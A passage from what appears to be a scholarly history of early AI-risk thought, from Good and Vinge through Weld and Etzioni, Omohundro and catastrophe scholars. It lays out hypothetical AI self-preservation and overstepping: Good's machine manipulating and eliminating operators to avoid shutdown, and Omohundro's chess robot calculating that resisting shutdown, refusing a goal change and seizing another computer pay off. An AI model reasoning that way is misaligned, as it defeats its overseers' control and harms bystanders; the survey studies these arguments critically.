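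Little of the paper deals with any of this, and its main subject is the brain. According to the contents list, about four of its 58 pages fall under "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", a heading that does not mention danger. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design such a machine, so he spent much of the paper on a theory of memory and meaning. According to his abstract, he adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells act together as units.

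Later readers have often met Good's argument as a quotation. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends by calling the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". It leaves out his condition that the machine be docile, so a reader could easily take him for an enthusiast who saw no danger.

Good wrote more about control in a 1970 journal article. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his answer to people who proposed switching off the machine's power. Good wrote that the machine could recommend well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Good's story was about one machine, but Omohundro would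 later argue that almost any machine with goals would have reasons to protect itself.

He also considered a future in which machines had replaced people entirely. If machines could not be conscious, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting, but nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero and preferred it to human societies in which most people live in misery, which he thought had negative value.

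Good proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines. He thought their effects would be so large that it was not too early to start, even if there was only a small chance that one would arrive soon. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, but they had not. The 2012 bibliography has only one entry for the ten years after Good's article, Versenyi's 1974 article.

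By 1982 Good was considering whether people should build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to answer the basic questions of ethics, which philosophers had failed to settle in 2,500 years. This doesn't fit well with his earlier advice to give machines the right aims. A machine with bad aims might give a false answer, and people who could not solve the problem themselves would struggle to recognize the error.

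### Shorter treatments, 1966 to 1988

In his 1966 book *Other Worlds Than Ours*, C. M. Cade asked what governments would do once they realised that they could build machines with superhuman intelligence. Limiting the information a machine received would make its advice less useful, but giving it full information would in effect hand the country over to it. Cade expected that someone would eventually build such a machine anyway, because any nation that accepted its machine's rule would quickly dominate the others. He thought this would end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes his argument, which gives a reason, missing from Good's account, for people to go ahead despite knowing the danger.

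In "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz borrowed Good's opening sentence and added the opposite possibility. In his version, people might have to build such a machine soon in order to survive, or it might take over and leave them with no purpose. He doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict which would happen, and he did not say how likely either outcome was. The 2012 bibliography does not list his article.

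Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names* in 1984. Muehlhauser's timeline lists the afterword with works about machines whose rules fail to capture everything that people value, such as a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots built to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life. Minsky was far better placed than most of these authors to influence AI researchers, but he raised the subject in an afterword to science fiction.

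In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued that people should build them anyway. He wrote that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous competitive advantages. But he also argued that a deadly virus or a large asteroid would come along sooner or later, and that a bigger, more capable culture would have a better chance of dealing with it. A culture that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever", meaning a chance greater than zero.

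Moravec's mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction every century, its chance of surviving 50 centuries is about half of one per cent, and in the long run it is certain to perish. If it halves the risk each century, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, its chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. But intelligent machines are themselves one of the risks, so the argument works only if they remove more danger than they add, and Moravec gave no figures for either. He also wrote about the survival of a culture, which might outlive the human species if machines carried it on.

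### Vinge's forecast

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, made the subject more urgent by giving it a date. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he thought it would match the power of the human brain within those thirty years. He admitted that hardware might not be enough, since people might never work out how to write the software. Hardware progress would then level off too, because people could not automate the design work.

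Burden and colleagues note that Vinge drew heavily on Good's intelligence explosion. He quoted Good's argument and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. But he did not examine how large the gains from each round of improvement would be, so his argument shares the weakness in step 4.

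Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned such work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Cade had made a similar argument about nations 27 years earlier, and Vinge extended it to companies and individuals. Several writers, including Vinge, also doubted that physical confinement would hold a machine much more intelligent than its keepers.

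Vinge hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more capable instead of building independent minds, would be safer. He had reservations about that too, since the first people to benefit might become a sinister elite, and humans have a long history of violent competition. He devotes one sentence of the essay to extinction before discussing fates he thought might be worse. A substantial part of the essay is about danger, more than in Turing's talks or Good's 1965 paper.

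Sceptics could point out that there was little evidence for any of this. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the early ideas lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. That criticism is fair to Vinge's predicted date and Good's intelligence explosion, but less fair to Wiener, who cited a real checkers program, though he extrapolated a long way from it.

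### Joy's proposal to give up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. The whole essay is about danger, but only part of it concerns AI.

Joy compared the three technologies with the nuclear weapons of the previous century. An engineered virus or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large, usually secret, facilities, but a small group might need only knowledge and ordinary equipment to misuse the new technologies. Private companies were also developing them for profit, with much less government control. He wrote that humanity was "on the cusp of the further perfection of extreme evil",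 a phrase that Proudfoot quotes as an example of the attitude Turing had mocked.

The comparison works better for viruses than for AI. A virus copies itself without any intelligence, whereas Joy's case about robots depended on forecasts, drawn largely from Kurzweil and Moravec, that computers would match the human mind by about 2030. He feared that superior robots would displace people, and that people might come to depend on machines too heavily to turn them off.

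He proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that humanity should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He recognised that governments would have to verify that companies were complying, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethics modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Butler had made a similar recommendation in an 1863 satire, which said that people should destroy "every machine of every sort".

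Kurzweil, who wrote the main reply, accepted that the dangers were real. But he argued that a broad ban would deprive people of medical and other benefits, and that only something like a totalitarian state could enforce it. Even then, the least responsible people would continue the work underground, and nobody would be developing defences. He was willing to give up narrower technologies, such as nanomachines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had projected the technology forward without allowing for how societies respond, such as by regulation and protest.

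Kurzweil's reply is especially strong against a ban on AI research. A researcher in 2000 needed only an ordinary computer and some knowledge, and a program that might one day become dangerous looked much like any other. Joy's precedents were also mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme. But Kurzweil showed only that relinquishment would have serious drawbacks and be hard to enforce. Joy could still be right about the size of the danger, which neither of them had a way to measure.

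### Ideas that kept coming back

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser concluded that these ideas developed gradually as they passed "from mind to mind" over many decades. The dates alone cannot show that, since two people can have the same idea independently. But some borrowing is clear. Lukasiewicz reworked Good's sentence, Vinge quoted Good, and Joy relied on Moravec. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler.

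More often, an author made a point that someone else had already made, without mentioning the earlier version. Wiener didn't refer to Turing's broadcasts, although both men described machines escaping human control. Readers could not easily have found *A Heretical Theory* in any case, because a journal printed it posthumously in a feature for documents "not readily available". These writers issued warnings over half a century, but hardly anyone tested an earlier argument or tried to repair it. Good's fourth step, for instance, was no better supported in Vinge's essay than it had been in 1965.

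The exchange between Wiener and Samuel was an exception, and later enthusiasts overlooked it. Muehlhauser's timeline and the 2012 bibliography both leave out Wiener's article. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong contributor who had come across the article was struck by how much its themes overlapped with the site's discussions. When a reader complained in a comment under the timeline that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, although Samuel had done so in *Science* in 1960.

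## Technical papers and textbooks in AI, 1993 to 2008

The essayists told AI researchers that machines might become dangerous, but gave them little to work on. A technical literature needs a problem defined precisely enough for researchers to agree on whether they have solved it. It also needs a formal model, which describes the machine and its surroundings in mathematics or code, and a proof or an experiment about that model. Between 1993 and 2008 a few researchers met some of these conditions. The best models were of small programs that could do only limited damage, and papers about very capable machines relied mostly on verbal arguments.

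### Weld and Etzioni's rules for a planning program

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took their problem from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The first of his three laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni, both at the University of Washington, asked how a programmer could state this law so that a real program could follow it.

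Their examples were modest. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", a program that operates a computer on a user's behalf, is told to get a disk below 90 per cent full, and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Both machines do exactly what their users asked, like the machines in Wiener's bottle factory.

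The softbot's central part is a planner. Given a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their effects, it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An ordinary planner accepts any successful sequence. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. But it would then have to find the best plan instead of any adequate one, and in the worst case examine them all. They also considered making the program prove each action harmless before taking it, but this would be too slow. They settled on two simple kinds of constraint.

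The stricter one is called dont-disturb. Let C be a condition that the user cares about, W₀ the state of the world at the start, and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left guarantees the statement on its right. So anything covered by C that was true at the start must still be true after every action. The agent does not have to repair what was already wrong. If a user wants some files kept private and one is already public, the agent may leave it public. Constraints of this kind can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

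In Weld and Etzioni's worked example, the softbot must free some disk space and is considering deleting a file called paper.tex. The user has imposed this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so for every f, either a copy is on tape or f still exists as a file. At the start, paper.tex exists but has no copy on tape, so the constraint is true. Deleting the file would make both halves false and break the constraint. If the softbot copies the file to tape first, the first half becomes true and stays true after the deletion, so the two-step plan is safe.

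The planner finds this out by comparing each effect of a proposed action with each constraint and working out when the effect would do harm. Here the answer is "when paper.tex is not on tape". It then has four possible responses:

- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
- Confront it, if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, by making sure that they do not arise. This fails because the command deletes the file in all circumstances.
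- Evade it, by making the harmful condition false. The softbot can do this by backing up the file.
- Refuse to use the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

If the softbot has no tape drive and no other way to free space, it has to disobey its user. The test itself takes little computation, with a running time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni could not say how much the constraints would slow the whole search, because ruling out unsafe plans leaves fewer to examine but may also force the planner to search much further for a safe one.

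The other constraint, restore, allows a temporary mess. A softbot that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. With G as the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state counts, and the agent need not clean up a change that the goal requires. Safety therefore takes priority over orders, which take priority over tidiness. The planner reaches the goal first and then adds actions to clean up. Weld and Etzioni admitted that this could fail. If there are two ways to reach a goal and only one leaves a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may choose that one and never go back to try the other.

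The paper defines a problem, presents a formal model and analyzes the algorithms, but it reports no systematic experiment. It does not define harm, so the user has to list every condition worth protecting, and it is easy to get the list wrong. A softbot could free the disk space and satisfy the constraint by erasing the contents of paper.tex and leaving an empty file of the same name.

The model also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing else changes them, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true of a robot on a highway. Weld and Etzioni listed them among their open questions, and dealt only briefly with the other half of Asimov's law, on harm through inaction. They thought that a program that kept stopping people from hurting themselves would be extremely annoying, and that it might neglect useful work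 to spend all its time looking for dangers.

Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. Their worry was about the future of the technology, and they did not mention a threat to humanity. But they had turned an old warning about obedient machines into a problem concrete enough for a graduate student to start working on right away. They published the paper again in 2009, in a volume on the safety and security of multiagent systems, so the volume's editors evidently thought it was still relevant 15 years later.

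### Gordon's learning agents

A program that learns may become unsafe after someone has checked it. Diana Gordon, a machine learning researcher, worked on this problem in the late 1990s. ML Anthology's page *Gordon, Diana F* lists a 1998 conference paper called "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers", named after three kinds of fictional war machine. She followed it with a 59-page article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2000.

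Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* represents an agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a list of the situations the agent can be in and the moves between them. The agent learns by making small changes to this list, imitating biological evolution. A verification program checks that no path through the plan breaks certain rules, both before the agent starts and after every change. If the new plan fails, the agent repairs it.

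Verification takes time, and an agent that has to respond quickly may not have enough. Gordon mainly wanted to speed up the repeated checks. One of her solutions was to prove in advance that certain kinds of change can never break certain kinds of rule. Suppose a planetary rover must never drill while it is transmitting. A change that only removes possible moves cannot break that rule, so nobody needs to check it again unless a later change adds a move. Removing a move could still break a different rule, such as one requiring the rover to eventually send its report, so the proof has to specify the rule as well as the change.

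Gordon's work meets the requirements of a technical literature better than anything else from the period, and it bears directly on a worry in Yudkowsky's design documents, that a machine might lose its goals as it rewrote itself. But this kind of verification works only if the plan is small enough to check completely, and somebody still has to write the rules, so the problem of defining harm remains. Gordon's proofs apply to machines with a fixed list of situations and moves, while the machines in the catastrophe literature could redesign everything about themselves.

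### Machine ethics as a separate community

Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, wrote two articles on Asimov's laws for the magazine *Computer* in 1993 and 1994. According to Clarke, Asimov formulated the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in his story "Runaround". Clarke treated the stories as a long series of thought experiments in which robots repeatedly face ambiguous words and conflicting duties. He concluded that Asimov had in effect disproved his own idea, because no set of rules could reliably control a robot.

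In a 2000 paper, "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner, with Jason Zinser, asked how anyone could tell that a machine behaved morally. They considered a moral version of Turing's test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about moral matters and tries to tell them apart. But the judge might recognize the machine because it answered better than the person. They therefore considered asking the judge which of the two was less moral. The machine would pass if judges did not choose it more often than the person.

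By November 2005 enough researchers were working on machine ethics for AAAI to hold a symposium on it in Arlington, Virginia. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described a program there called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure every affected person would feel, how long it would last and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose an action has a 50 per cent chance of giving one person mild pleasure (+1) for three days, and is certain to give another strong displeasure (−2) for one day. It scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so Jeremy would rank it below doing nothing.

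Programs like Jeremy help explain why machine ethicists and writers on catastrophe had so little to do with each other. Jeremy chooses only from actions that its user has entered, and the user decides whether to follow its advice, so a mistake means that someone gets bad advice. Machine ethicists could build such a system with existing tools and compare its answers with those of human experts, but nobody could build a superintelligence to experiment on. A reviewer could reasonably ask what a paper about superintelligence had tested.

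The two groups also worked on different problems. Machine ethicists wanted to know which moral principles a machine should follow and how to program them. Writers on catastrophe feared that a machine more capable than its makers would do something they had not foreseen, perhaps while following its principles to the letter. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because a machine could discard even a perfect moral theory, and one that reliably keeps its goals is dangerous if those goals are bad. The groups had an obvious reason to cooperate, but machine ethicists mostly came from philosophy and applied computing, while SIAI, which published most of the writing on Friendly AI, was outside the universities.

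### Hall on unlimited self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the unstated premise that each machine can improve on the one before by enough for the gains to build up. Hall (2007) examined almost exactly this question in *Self-improving AI*, an 11-page paper in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. Many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that could improve itself indefinitely as the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt to build one had stalled.

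Hall used "universality" to mean the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. The term comes from the theory of computing, where a universal machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Hall distinguished universality from human-level intelligence. If people can build a machine as clever as themselves, that machine can presumably build another equally clever one, but it does not follow that either can build a better one.

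He also separated it from speed. He expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster in ten years at the same cost, so a program that started at human level would soon work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in 10 minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It would still be unable to understand anything that a person could never understand. (One of Hall's figures is too generous. He had the machine reading an average book in a second, which implies that a person can read one in 17 minutes.)

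The first argument against universality is that chimpanzees can learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. Human learning also slows down in adulthood, and nobody's intelligence grows exponentially. In AI, the most promising self-improving programs were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had written to discover new concepts, and both stalled. A more theoretical argument is that a program cannot learn from examples without prior assumptions about what to look for. Strong assumptions speed up learning but restrict what the program can learn, while weak ones make it too slow for large problems.

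On the other side, Hall cited an ideal method of prediction, devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there is no obvious limit to how closely one could approximate it. Hall also pointed out that living cells can reproduce themselves even though factories cannot, so engineers' failure to build something does not make it impossible. Evolution is also a kind of search, and by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.

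Hall found an argument based on the scientific community the most compelling. A scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but there seems to be no limit to what scientists can learn collectively over the centuries. If engineers could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a system that worked like a community of scientists. Hall concluded that universality is possible, and suggested that the average person might fall just short of it. He wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and thought this agreed with the roughly one per cent of people who become scientists or engineers. The agreement is loose, because only about four people in a thousand score above 140 on the usual scale.

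The argument from science is also weaker than Hall thought. Scientists have not reached a limit yet, but that does not prove there is none. Their output has grown along with their numbers, budgets and instruments, and none of that growth required anyone to become more intelligent. A machine could match the scientific community and still improve slowly if it had to wait for laboratories and experiments.

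Hall defined a problem and set out both sides fairly, which the essayists had seldom done. But he offered no proof, no experiment, and no equation for how ability would grow from one version to the next. He also had doubts about how self-improvement would begin, and by 2008 he was arguing that a machine might need greater than human ability to start it. The abstract of the 2007 paper does not mention danger. Even if everything in the paper was right, someone still had to show why a self-improving machine would be harmful.

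### Omohundro's chess robot

Stephen Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, tried to show this. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) sets out his full argument, with a mathematical appendix. A ten-page version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), appeared in the proceedings of AGI-08. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation in Memphis, shows that machine ethicists and writers on catastrophe did sometimes meet. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots and joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful. He said that unless it was designed very carefully, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

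Omohundro first argued that any sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent has a utility function and a set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is. It scores an action a by its expected utility, which is the utility U of each possible outcome o multiplied by the probability of that outcome, added up over all outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

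It then takes the action with the highest score. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency rules acts as if they choose this way.

Nothing requires a machine to satisfy those rules, so Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued from what an agent loses by breaking them. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley would, at $5 a drive, spend $15 to end up where they started, and then set off again. Omohundro called weaknesses like this "vulnerabilities" and said that an agent without any must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

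Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such mistakes only if they keep happening and leave the animal with fewer offspring. A self-improving machine could search its own program for every weakness it might ever have, and would have a reason to remove them all unless doing so took too many resources.

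Omohundro then asked what such a machine would do, whatever its goal. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the total number of games it wins. It wins five games a day and could run for another 100 days, for a total of 500 wins. The following table gives its expected wins in three situations, using invented figures.

| Situation | If it cooperates | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator plans to turn it off after 10 days. Resistance has a 20 per cent chance of success, and failure means that the operator turns it off at once. | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 0 = 100 |
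| Its operator wants to give it the goal of winning at checkers instead, starting today. | 0 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| It could spend 10 days trying to take over someone else's computer, which would double its wins per day. The attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. | 100 × 5 = 500 | 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 450 = 675 |

In each case the robot expects to win more games by not cooperating. It would resist its operator if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of success, although nobody had programmed it to value its own survival. It might win thousands of games of checkers with its new goal, but it judges the change by its present goal, which gives no value to winning at checkers. The calculation would be the same if the other computer belonged to a hospital, because patients do not appear in the utility function.

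Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless someone deliberately counteracted them. In the third situation, designers could make the robot subtract 300 wins for trying to take over somebody else's computer, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt would then be worth 675 − 300 = 375, less than the 500 from leaving the computer alone. But the designers would need a suitable penalty for every harmful method the robot might find, the difficulty Weld and Etzioni left to their users.

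The numbers also depend on the robot having a goal with no natural end. A robot that only wanted to win today's game would lose nothing if its operator turned it off tomorrow. Omohundro thought the drive to acquire resources would be especially strong in machines with a long time horizon, which might even want to build spaceships because most resources are in space.

Omohundro recognised three exceptions to the rule that a machine would protect its utility function. It might have a peculiar goal that refers to the utility function itself. It might save memory by deleting part of a very large utility function that it never expected to use. And it might add a desire for revenge, to deter others by letting them know it would retaliate even at a loss. He credited the third exception to Carl Shulman, who was in the audience.

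Omohundro thought simple prohibitions would not help much. If designers gave a machine a revulsion against changing its own program, it might build another machine to do the work, and he thought trying to block every such route was hopeless. He saw benefits in some of the drives. A drive towards efficiency would produce better software, and one towards creativity might produce music and poetry. He wanted people to choose the utility functions of such machines with great care, and did not propose that they stop building them.

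### Would real machines behave like this?

In his talk, Omohundro applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including more capable versions of all those at the conference. This is his most doubtful claim. Mark Waser, another AGI researcher, argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend to behave ethically, and so would be less dangerous than Omohundro thought.

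Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed Omohundro's argument in more detail a few years later in *AI prediction case study 5*. They thought it nearly certain that AI systems could develop these drives, but found that he needed extra assumptions to show that they very probably would. The theorem shows that an inconsistent agent can lose resources, but not that it will lose enough to make a complete redesign worthwhile. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely let anyone cheat them in the same way repeatedly. A machine that was equally good at avoiding large losses would have little reason to change.

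A machine with several loosely defined goals might have a reason not to adopt a utility function, because it could permanently lose some of those goals. An agent that adopts a utility function will sacrifice anything the function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. Armstrong and his colleagues added that the pressure to be consistent is strongest among competitors looking for weaknesses, and that agents in a group might all agree to remain less than fully rational to keep the group together.

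They also pointed out that any series of decisions maximises some utility function. A robot that lets its operator turn it off, for example, maximises a function that gives a high score to doing so. The theorem alone therefore does not show whether a machine will resist being turned off. Predicting that it will requires the further assumption that its goal is something simple, like winning at chess. They thought this assumption reasonable, since human values are probably very hard to program, but Omohundro had not proved it.

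They also used people as a counterexample, since many do not try to become more rational and some give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A reader commented that this does not count against Omohundro, who treated rationality as a means to other goals and would expect people to give it up when doing so gets them what they want. The reply accounts for the example about pleasure, but it does not show that people have the single consistent set of goals that the theory requires.

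Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, answered his critics with a shorter version of his argument. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. He said the same reasoning applied to companies, insect hives and bacteria, and that the only exceptions were "perverse" goals such as wanting to be off. This is a good answer to people who said he was attributing human emotions to machines, but it shows only what a system should do if it has such a goal and understands that it can affect its own off switch.

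Most chess programs do not meet that condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, is sceptical about the drives, and ordinary chess software gives that view some support. The software searches through board positions, none of which represents the computer it runs on, so it will not resist being turned off, however well it plays. Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. That definition excludes such software but could include a robot that plans its own day.

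Two of Omohundro's drives can also conflict, because a machine that cannot be sure its improved version will keep the same goals has a reason not to improve itself. Omohundro said that such a machine would deliberate carefully before changing itself, and assumed that it would usually find a safe way to do so. Scholars still disagree about this. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects the drive towards self-improvement, but warns that AI could deceive people, hack computers and control weapons without such a drive.

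Armstrong and his colleagues suggested a more modest use for Omohundro's work, in which his machine is an idealisation like the simplified people described by economists' supply and demand curves. Those curves are useful even though real people differ from the simplified ones. Designers could similarly ask how their own system differs from Omohundro's machine and whether the difference makes it safer. On this reading, his papers supply a formal model that researchers could apply to very capable machines, which nobody else had done so clearly before 2008. But the theorem he relied on was about consistent choice, and he reasoned informally from it to his conclusions about resistance and theft. In 2016 he was still asking for "a rigorous science of the behavior of goal-driven systems", and he welcomed a recent formal analysis of the drives by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a start.

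### What the standard textbook told students

Most AI students in these years probably learned about the risks, if at all, from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The first edition (1995) ended with a section called "What if we do succeed?", which took up at most three of the book's roughly 900 pages.

The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003) had about four pages on the ethics and risks of developing AI. They listed six possible harms, including unemployment, the loss of privacy and the end of the human race, so only part of the section was about catastrophe. They cited Good and Vinge but doubted that technical progress would accelerate without limit, since earlier technologies had improved quickly for a time and then levelled off.

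In the third edition, published at the end of 2009, the section took up about six of the book's more than 1,100 pages and cited Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Russell and Norvig now also described three ways an AI system could go wrong. It might misjudge the state of the world, its designers might give it the wrong utility function, or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended. Students already met utility functions and learning algorithms earlier in the book, so they could now see the danger as a problem in their own subject. The section was still very short, but AI researchers trained after 1995 could not easily say that nobody had raised the question.

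## Philosophers and catastrophe scholars, 1996 to 2008

Unlike the programmers, people who wrote about disasters in general came to AI by listing things that might destroy civilisation and asking whether intelligent machines belonged on the list. Between 1996 and 2008 most of them decided that machines did, though they usually gave the subject no more than a few sentences or pages.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

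Leslie's *The End of the World*, published in 1996 by Routledge, an academic publisher, covers war, pollution and disease in its first chapter. Computers come in the second, "Other Dangers", along with asteroids, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) summarised his case for Times Higher Education, a weekly newspaper for universities. He thought that "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, was probably two or three centuries away, and that full-sized computers posed the nearer threat. They helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. His last reason, and the only one involving machines more intelligent than people, was that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century.

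Leslie stressed the danger that people might choose to let computers replace them, which safer programming would not prevent, whereas Wiener had worried about a badly chosen purpose. Leslie pointed out that several AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced everybody. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he again listed "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". He also counted as a danger the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep humanity in existence.

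Two of the book's seven chapters are on the doomsday argument, which Leslie developed from an idea of the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, explained it with two urns. One holds balls numbered from 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered from 1 to a million, but you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you can be 99.999 per cent sure that the left urn is the small one. Carter and Leslie applied the same reasoning to a person's place in the order of human births. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human being, which is much more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will.

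Leslie had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and after considering this argument he raised it to 40. Suppose, to take invented totals, that 100 billion people will ever live if extinction comes soon, and 1.3 trillion if it does not. Being the 60 billionth is then 13 times as likely if extinction comes soon. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives a shift of the size that Leslie described:

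(0.05 × 13) ÷ (0.05 × 13 + 0.95) ≈ 0.41

The calculation raises the total risk without identifying any hazard, so it is not evidence that AI in particular is dangerous. It is also unclear how to apply it to AI. Bostrom noted that people who did not see replacement by superior computers as a disaster might count those computers among humanity's successors, and would then be calculating the date of a different doomsday. By 2002 he thought the argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to humanity's actual situation.

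Allemang (1996), reviewing the book for *Quill & Quire*, complained that Leslie gave this theory too much space. Smith's critical notice, *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), reviewed the book at length in a philosophy journal, so it did reach professional philosophers. But the publisher's description mentions asteroids, supernovas and genetic engineering and not computers, so a reader interested in AI would have had little reason to open it.

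### Putting a number on disaster

Martin Rees wrote *Our Final Century* (2003) for general readers. He thought civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He worried especially about what a few people could do with powerful technology, and bet that by 2020 a single act of bioterror or biological accident would cause a million casualties. He discussed superintelligent machines more briefly and more doubtfully, placing Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

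Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (Oxford University Press, 2004) also listed superintelligent robots as a danger, but analysed four others in detail: asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. Posner used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss multiplied by its probability. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. If an accelerator had a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, which one could compare with the value of the experiments.

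That probability was an assumption too, but physicists had evidence to base it on. Cosmic rays have been colliding at higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and the Earth has survived. There was no similar record for superintelligent machines. Posner also suggested working backwards from what governments spend. A government that will pay no more than $6 million a year to remove a risk of losing $600 trillion is behaving as if the risk were at most one in 100 million a year. This calculation needs no prior estimate of the probability, so it could have been applied to AI as well as to asteroids.

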